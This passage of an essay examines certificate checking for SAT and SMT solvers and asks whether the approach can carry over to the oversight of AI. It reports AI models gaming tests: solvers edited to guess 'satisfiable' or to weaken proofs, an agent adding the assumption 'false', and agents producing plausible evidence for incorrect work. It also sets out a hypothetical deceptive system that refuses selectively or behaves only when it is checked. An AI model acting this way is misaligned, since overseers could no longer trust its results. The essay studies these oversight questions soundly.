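Checking still puts a parallel solver at a disadvantage. In 2024 a version of Mallob with real-time checking came third in the parallel track, solving 345 problems to the winner's 353. In 2026 the unchecked version won with 300, and SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) describes the checked one as significantly weaker. According to *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026), the unchecked version runs Kissat and a chain of simplification programs, while the checked version runs CaDiCaL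 because it needs a solver that writes hints.

Contests for other kinds of solver require less. SMT-COMP (2026), the annual contest for SMT solvers, has five tracks. One validates "satisfiable" answers, but none is for proofs of "unsatisfiable" ones. According to PB Competition (2026), the contest for pseudo-Boolean solvers uses VeriPB and CakePB. For its optimisation problems with weighted constraints, however, PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) warns that "an UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable", because the organisers check only that no other solver has found a solution.

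### Railways, processors and the cloud

The clearest industrial example is a railway interlocking, the system that stops signals and points from sending trains into each other. Behnia, Mammar and colleagues proved that trains on line 3bis of the Paris Metro cannot collide or derail under its interlocking. They used a commercial engine from Prover Technology, with added features for producing certified proofs. The demand for these proofs came from the system's SIL 4 safety assessment, in which they could replace testing. SIL 4 is the highest safety level for such equipment.

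Prover now sells a tool called Prover Certifier for the final verification of such systems. According to the vendor's description in the catalogue of UNIFE, the European rail industry association, the inspection company TÜV NORD has certified the tool for SIL 4 work. The description doesn't cover how the tool checks a solver's answers.

The French company Systerel sells S3, a SAT-based toolset for proving the safety of railway control systems. Fazekas and colleagues cite it as an example of proofs in industrial use, and Pollitt also names Systerel as an industrial user, but neither says what Systerel checks. Some other railway interlocking tools use z3, and researchers have used a correctness proof in Rocq to develop a checker for z3's RUP logs for these tools.

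The evidence that processor designers check certificates is indirect. Centaur Technology, which designed x86 processors, verified parts of its designs with the theorem prover ACL2, using SAT solvers for some of the work. ACL2 has a verified LRAT checker, so Centaur's engineers could have checked certificates, but that doesn't show that they routinely did.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) translates customers' access policies into SMT formulas to check, for example, whether any outsider could read a customer's files. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that none could. Fazekas and colleagues name AWS as a company that has adopted proofs, citing Neha Rungta's 2022 paper *A billion SMT queries a day*, but they don't say whether AWS checks a certificate before it answers a customer. Several of Sundance's developers work at AWS, and the solver's parser comes from the Amazon Trusted Solver team. This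 is evidence that AWS researches the subject, but not that it checks certificates in production.

### Proof assistants that do not take the solver's word

Proof assistants routinely check solver answers, because their users want a theorem, not a verdict. Lean's command `bv_decide`, for example, proves statements about machine integers. Suppose a user wants to prove, for 32-bit numbers x and y, that

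(x AND y) + (x OR y) = x + y

where AND and OR act on each bit. The command negates the equation, bit-blasts it with a translation that has a correctness proof in Lean, and runs CaDiCaL on the clauses. If Lean's verified LRAT checker accepts the certificate, the user gets a theorem. If the equation is false, CaDiCaL finds an assignment, which the command reports as values of x and y that break it. The check uses native evaluation, so the theorem depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

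Isabelle's `smt` method avoids this dependence on a compiler. It sends a goal to an SMT solver and replays the returned proof step by step through Isabelle's kernel. It can store certificates in a file so later runs don't need the solver. Users can switch off the replay and accept the solver's answer as an "oracle", in which case Isabelle records that the theorem depends on the oracle.

### Why program verifiers skip the check

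Verus, Dafny and F* accept a program if the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. Shah and colleagues write that "program verifiers do not check solver proofs". The verdict therefore depends on the solver, usually z3, and on the translation into queries. This affects widely used software, such as Amazon's encryption library for AWS customers, which its developers verified in Dafny.

Shah and colleagues attribute the lack of proof checking to the overhead of proofs and the optimisations that solvers may have to switch off to produce them. Overhead is no longer a good reason to skip checking for SAT, where checking a CaDiCaL run makes the user wait about 10% longer. With z3, proofs add a lot of overhead on Dafny's queries but very little on F*'s. Sundance shows that logging can add little overhead, since it solves 75% of the new Verus queries within a second with proofs on, compared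 with 62% for z3 and 61% for cvc5.

Switching to Sundance would still take a lot of work. With a one-minute limit per query, it solves about a tenth fewer of those Verus queries than z3 does without producing proofs. Shah and colleagues attribute z3's lead to its better methods for choosing quantifier instances, and to the years that verifiers and their users have spent adapting to z3. Even a newer version of the same solver can cause trouble. When Verus replaced version 4.12.5 of z3 with version 4.16.0, proofs stopped working in six other projects as well as in Verus's own tests and standard library. A team that changed solvers to get certificates would probably have to repair many more proofs.

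The loss of optimisations is a weaker objection for program verifiers than for most users of SMT solvers, because verifiers often turn off z3's general-purpose features anyway, including one of its main ways of finding quantifier instances. The objection still applies to parallel SAT solving, as Mallob's two versions show.

Unsupported theories still prevent some queries from being certified, though this obstacle is shrinking. Shah and colleagues left out 9% of the new Verus queries, 7% of the Dafny queries and 3% of the F* queries because they used bit-vectors, nonlinear arithmetic, strings or other theories that Sundance doesn't support. Philipp has already certified queries that use bit-vectors. Even small gaps matter because a program with a single uncertified query still depends on the solver for that query.

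The best-supported reason why certificates go unchecked is that few users ask for them. In 2024, AWS engineers asked the SAT Competition for shorter time limits and better-tested solvers, and the published summary of their feedback doesn't mention proofs. SAT solver developers added support for certificates when the competition required them, but SMT-COMP has no such rule. Verifier developers also have little reason to build a checking step while the solver they depend on is slow to produce proofs and leaves them incomplete.

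### When an unchecked answer is good enough

Some answers don't need a certificate. Programmers often rerun a verifier after every few edits to see which parts of a proof still fail. A wrong "verified" at that stage does little harm if someone checks the finished program. A wrong "unsatisfiable" also does little harm in a tool that searches for bugs, because the tool misses one bug but wouldn't have found them all anyway.

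Wrong answers also seem to be rare on ordinary queries. The 2024 SAT Competition found none in its main track, and Philipp's certificates show that z3 was right on all 3,726 of his Verus queries. Three programs account for 95% of those queries, so they are far from an independent random sample. The same result on such a sample would put z3's error rate below about 1 in 1,200 with 95% confidence, but the rate on other code could be higher.

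A low error rate is less reassuring at scale. With a billion queries a day, one wrong answer in a million would mean a thousand every day. Past error rates are also a poor guide when a user is looking for the solver's mistakes. Philipp points out that an AI agent rewarded for passing a verifier has a reason to find them, and he cites a model that learned to pass by adding the assumption "false", from which anything follows. A certificate check would stop an agent from exploiting a bug in the solver, but it would not stop that trick, because the solver's proof would be valid.

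Teams can get most of the benefit of certificates without checking every run. They could leave proofs off during development and require certificates for each release, when a wrong answer matters most and nobody is waiting for a quick reply. Verifiers based on z3 would still need better proof support, because a query that z3 solves only with proofs turned off would delay the release.

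## How far the precedent carries over to AI systems

The theorems about verified checkers assume nothing about the solver, so they also hold when an AI model writes the certificate. This suggests that if people can rely on individual answers from a solver they don't understand, they can do the same with an AI system, as long as each output comes with a certificate they can check. They wouldn't need to know how the system works or whether it is honest.

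Certificates work for SAT under four conditions, and the argument carries over only where an AI system's work meets them too.

| Condition | How SAT solving meets it |
|---|---|
| an exact statement | a formula is a list of clauses, and "unsatisfiable" has only one meaning |
| an affordable certificate | the solver logs steps it takes anyway, and checking a CaDiCaL run adds about 10% to the wait |
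| a small verified checker | the definitions behind an LRAT checker can fit in 26 lines |
| output that is only data | the checker reads the certificate, and nobody runs it as a program |

### Language models that rewrite SAT solvers

The argument carries over most easily when the AI system's product is a SAT solver, because the new solver can print ordinary certificates. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system built mainly at Nvidia, in which two Claude models worked from the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. Over 70 rounds, one model planned changes and the other made them.

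Each new version had to compile, then pass tests on 115 easy formulas and on a larger set of problems with known answers. On the larger set, it had to support every answer with a satisfying assignment or a DRAT proof, which separate programs checked. A single wrong answer or invalid proof disqualified the version. Versions that passed were then tested for speed on the 400 problems from the 2024 competition.

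The best version solved 347 of the 2025 competition's problems, which were not used to develop it. The human-designed winner solved 334 on the same machines. According to Yu and colleagues, no version that passed the correctness tests gave a wrong answer on the competition problems. Over the 70 rounds, four versions failed those tests, 11 crashed on some problems and nine were much slower.

The tests were necessary because the models tried shortcuts. In an early trial, before Yu and colleagues wrote fixed rules for the models, 7 of 20 rounds failed. Some edits made the solver stop early and guess that the formula was satisfiable, and others weakened the proofs. Checking the assignment or the proof catches both. Speed has no such certificate, so the researchers withheld the competition's scoring formula for the first 33 rounds to encourage the models to improve the solver in general and not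 learn tricks for the score.

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) uses a similar test and rejects any modified solver if drat-trim rejects one of its proofs. Since drat-trim has had soundness bugs, a verified checker would be a better choice. In both projects, the tests cover only a sample of problems, so anyone who uses the resulting solver on a new problem still has to check the answer. The same is true of human-written solvers such as Kissat, whose answers are no easier to check.

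AI-written SMT solvers are less reassuring. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (Janota and Jakubův, 2026) describes primo, a solver of about 35,000 lines for linear real arithmetic that agents wrote in roughly a month. Its tuned version solved 504 of 519 problems from the 2026 SMT competition, compared with 502 for opensmt, the winner of that category. Janota and Jakubův tested primo by fuzzing, which they say was not always sufficient, and they describe no certificates. Primo also answered 95 of the 124 problems that have no recorded answer in the standard library for this theory. Other solvers answered most of those 95, so comparing answers would catch some mistakes. Still, Farkas coefficients make certificates for this theory easy to check, so there is little excuse for leaving them out.

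Getting an agent to write the code for certificates may be harder than getting it to write the solver. Janota and Mirek Olšák had earlier directed an agent to build a solver that writes proofs for Lean. *LLM2SMT* (2026) calls producing these proofs the most challenging part of the project. The agent needed a lot of human help, and Lean still rejects the proofs for some problems. The agent understood how the proofs should look and repaired several invalid ones, but it struggled to record everything the solver had worked out while solving a problem.

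### Agents that write the checkers as well

In these projects, people had already supplied the checker. Philipp had AI agents write the checkers too, and prove them correct. The agents produced about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. He decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the rest. His central rule was that an agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count. Before any work became part of the system, a separate agent rebuilt it from scratch and ran all the tests again.

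The most serious error was in the step before the certificate, where Verus translates its claims into queries for z3. To catch wrong translations, Philipp's agents wrote a formal description of Verus's intermediate language and a program, the validator, that compares each query with the claim it should express. Four of six independent reviews of this description found errors, although the validator had reported complete success every time. The fourth review found the spurious proof, which came from two programs splitting a name differently.

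Other checks the agents wrote for themselves were also less reliable than they seemed. One agent found and reported that a comparison it relied on had compared no files, because the file names were wrong. Philipp concludes that agents produce "plausible evidence for incorrect work". His data can't show whether any of the errors were attempts to game the tests. This makes no difference to a user of certificates, since a check that the agent can't influence guards against both mistakes and deception.

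Philipp also red-teamed the system by planting defects to see whether it would accept a false claim. The verified checkers did not fail, but the process rules around them had gaps, which he then closed.

The independence of the reviews is the weakest part of the experiment. Reviewing agents worked separately from the authoring agents, but all of them used Claude models, and almost all used the same one, so a reviewer may share the author's blind spots. Philipp suggests using another model family for one member of each pair. He also points out that his account describes a single project, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Still, anyone can rerun the checks on the finished checkers without knowing how the agents made them.

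Certifying all 3,726 Verus queries and validating their translation took about 22 minutes, on top of the 23 or so that Verus itself had taken. That roughly doubles the total time, which is acceptable for a release but annoying after every edit.

After the false proof of July 2026, Lean's developers used AI in the same way to strengthen its kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. Claude's proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche never accepts a proof of "false". It checks Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. A compiler bug could still affect it, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.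 AI has helped more with the small verified checker than with any of the other three conditions.

### Certificates for machines that move

AI models can also propose certificates for physical systems, if someone has described the system with equations. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, had a language model look for proofs that a controlled system, such as a robot or an aircraft, stays stable or never enters a dangerous state. One of their examples has two changing quantities, x and y, and two controls, u and v:

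x′ = y + u,  y′ = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + v

Here x′ and y′ are the rates of change. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The model proposed the controls u = −x/(1 + x²) and v = −y/(1 + y²), together with a "barrier function":

W = 1 − x² − y²

W is positive inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. The proposal keeps the system safe if four claims hold:

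- Both controls stay within their limits, from −1 to 1.
- W is not negative at any starting point.
- W is negative at every forbidden point.
- W increases whenever the system is on the circle.

The system then starts inside the circle and turns back whenever it reaches the edge, so it never enters the forbidden region, which lies entirely outside. This can be shown without simulating any of the infinitely many paths the system could take.

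Only the last claim takes some work. With the proposed controls, the rate of change of W is

W′ = 2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) + (x²/5 − 7/5)xy + 0.4(1 + cos x)y²

On the circle x² + y² = 1, the first two terms add up to at least 1, because 1 + x² and 1 + y² are at most 2. The third term is at least −0.7, because xy lies between −½ and ½. The fourth can't be negative, so W′ is at least 0.3.

To check a claim, LLM2Cert uses SMT solvers to search for a counterexample and treats an "unsatisfiable" result as proof. Solvers settled the first three claims this way. For the last, only cvc5 could handle the query, and it timed out, so an agent wrote a Lean proof, which Lean accepted on the third attempt. Across 105 test problems, Cao and colleagues verified 81 proposals, 22 of which solvers could not settle without Lean.

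This is real progress on a problem engineers care about, but "verified" covers two different levels of trust. Lean's kernel checks every Lean proof, while an "unsatisfiable" result from z3 or cvc5 comes with no certificate in this system and so depends on an unverified solver. Certificates would remove that dependence wherever a format covers the query. The theorem would still be only about the equations, so a real machine with a worn joint or a slow motor may leave the circle without contradicting anything Lean has checked.

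### Buzzard's questions

Exact formal statements take work even in pure mathematics, where there is no machine whose behavior could differ from its equations. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers produced by an AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

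A month later Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) what to ask before believing such a proof, especially if an AI system wrote it. In short, his questions are:

1. Is the statement in Lean the same as the one in the paper?
2. Can Lean compile the code?
3. Is that statement what the code actually proves?
4. Does the proof work only because of a kernel bug?

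About 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code fail at the first question, because the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases covered the main theorem, and Buzzard thinks it released some formalisations before they were complete. He has no reason to expect the remaining ones to fail his tests, but nobody has yet done the tests for many of them.

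Reading the statement can be difficult even for an expert. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is worse, because Lean will accept its proof. For the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math formalised with AI in October, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked every definition that matters. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A proof of that length would probably have failed somewhere if a definition were wrong, but this is a much weaker assurance than reading 26 lines.

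Answering his second question can be expensive. Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. If few people can afford to check a certificate, everyone else has to rely on those few, as with the Pythagorean triples proof.

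A small example suggests that most problems arise with the first question. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a self-audit of a website written by an AI model, which applied the four questions to the site's 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. After repairs, six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site had claimed more than the files proved. AI agents compared the statements with the files, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

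Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different objection in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the proof in its paper. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, and someone who only needs the result can rely on it. But a mathematician who reads the paper for its method can't assume that Lean has checked that method. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore translate every text faithfully, but a person can still read one theorem carefully, which is all that the certificate argument requires.

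### Deceptive certificates, refusals and side effects

If the statement is right and the checker is correct, the checker's theorem covers every certificate, including those from a system that is far cleverer than its users and wants to mislead them. Such a system could succeed only by finding a mistake in the trusted base. This is the strongest reason to take the SAT precedent seriously, since few other methods of oversight stay as strong when the system being overseen becomes more capable.

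The theorem covers only acceptance, however, so the user learns nothing about a formula unless the checker accepts a certificate. A system that could refute a formula can answer "unknown", or send a broken certificate, without contradicting the theorem. If an ordinary solver does this, the user can try another one. The problem becomes serious if one AI system can solve problems that no other system can. If such a system were used to certify that chip designs are free of faults, it could promptly certify one company's designs and claim to be stuck on a competitor's. Every certificate it produced would be valid, and nobody could tell whether it was unable to certify the competitor's designs or unwilling to.

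A system can also choose which valid answer to give. Many timetables may satisfy all of a school's written rules, and a checker accepts any of them, including one that gives a particular teacher every bad slot. The school can add a rule against this, but only after someone has thought of it.

The theorem also doesn't cover side effects, such as what the program that wrote the certificate did with the network or the disk. It covers only the relation between a formula and a certificate. Philipp notes that even a verified checker could secretly copy its input elsewhere and still satisfy its theorem. The usual protection is to run the program in isolation. Buzzard did this with Anthropic's Lean code before compiling it, since AI-written code could in principle delete his files. Isolation works well when the only output is a proof. But people often want AI systems to write code they will run,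 or to take actions such as sending messages and moving money, and in those cases the side effects are the purpose.

Users also can't infer a system's motives from an accepted certificate. A system that intends to deceive them has good reason to supply valid certificates whenever someone checks, and to wait for a task where nobody does. A long record of accepted certificates from a solver such as Kissat is fair evidence that its unchecked answers are usually right too, because its bugs are accidents. If a system may be able to tell when its users are checking, the same record is evidence only for the answers they checked.

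### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers want to extend the approach from single answers to the overall behaviour of AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) propose in *Provably Safe Systems* that AI systems and the hardware they run on be built so that they provably meet requirements set by humans. They consider this the only path that guarantees control over AI that is more capable than people. Their case relies on the same asymmetry as SAT certificates, in that finding a proof may take a very powerful AI system but a short, simple program can check it. It also relies on the fact that even a superintelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible.

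*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) turned this into a more detailed programme with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. Others can then check the proof. Engineers who use SAT solvers already work in a similar way, with a description of the design in place of the world model. LLM2Cert also fits the pattern, with its equations as the world model and the forbidden region as the specification. Alessandro Abate co-wrote both papers.

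*Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes a narrower case for using formal methods to oversee AI. It argues that informal review will not keep up as the arguments models produce become too hard for experts to follow. With formal proofs, people only have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant.

Critics reply that nobody can write that statement for the harms people fear most. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies to symbols and models, not to the world, and that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model precisely enough. For example, a rule might forbid an AI system from helping anyone make a molecule that harms people. Stating that rule exactly would require a model of the human body that predicts the effect of every molecule, and biology has nothing close to that. For manipulation or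 political harm, it is not even clear what the variables would be.

Supporters can answer that a model doesn't have to be exact to be safe. The empty hexagon proof was valid even though its formula left out some rules of geometry. A world model can be crude in the same way, as long as it allows everything that could happen. Engineers do this when they assume a range of values for friction or wind.

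The more a model allows, the less anyone can prove with it. A model of human behaviour loose enough to be certainly true would allow almost any reaction to almost any message, including disastrous ones, so no useful system would pass. A tighter model makes proofs possible again, but it may exclude the reaction that does the damage. A mathematician can prove that each rule about points in the plane holds, but nobody can prove a rule about how people respond to an argument. Testing such a rule on past cases won't help much against a system that searches for exceptions.

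The record in exact domains doesn't suggest that specifications will become easy either. Philipp's agents found that the published standard for SMT queries contains a definition that doesn't parse because of a misplaced bracket. He also knows of three bugs in the part of Verus that reads programs, each of which lets an ordinary program pass with a false claim. The resulting query is unsatisfiable, so its certificate is valid. These are mistakes about code and arithmetic, where experts agree on the right answer.

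The critics are right, at least for now, about any proof that an AI system is safe in general, but the supporters have a good case for parts of the problem that engineers can already describe exactly, such as an operating system that keeps a program away from certain files or a controller that holds a machine within set limits. Such guarantees could matter a great deal even if nobody ever finds a definition of harm. An AI system that can't leave its sandbox has fewer ways to cause side effects, and proving that a sandbox has no holes is a software problem. The proof still wouldn't cover what the system's output persuades users to do.
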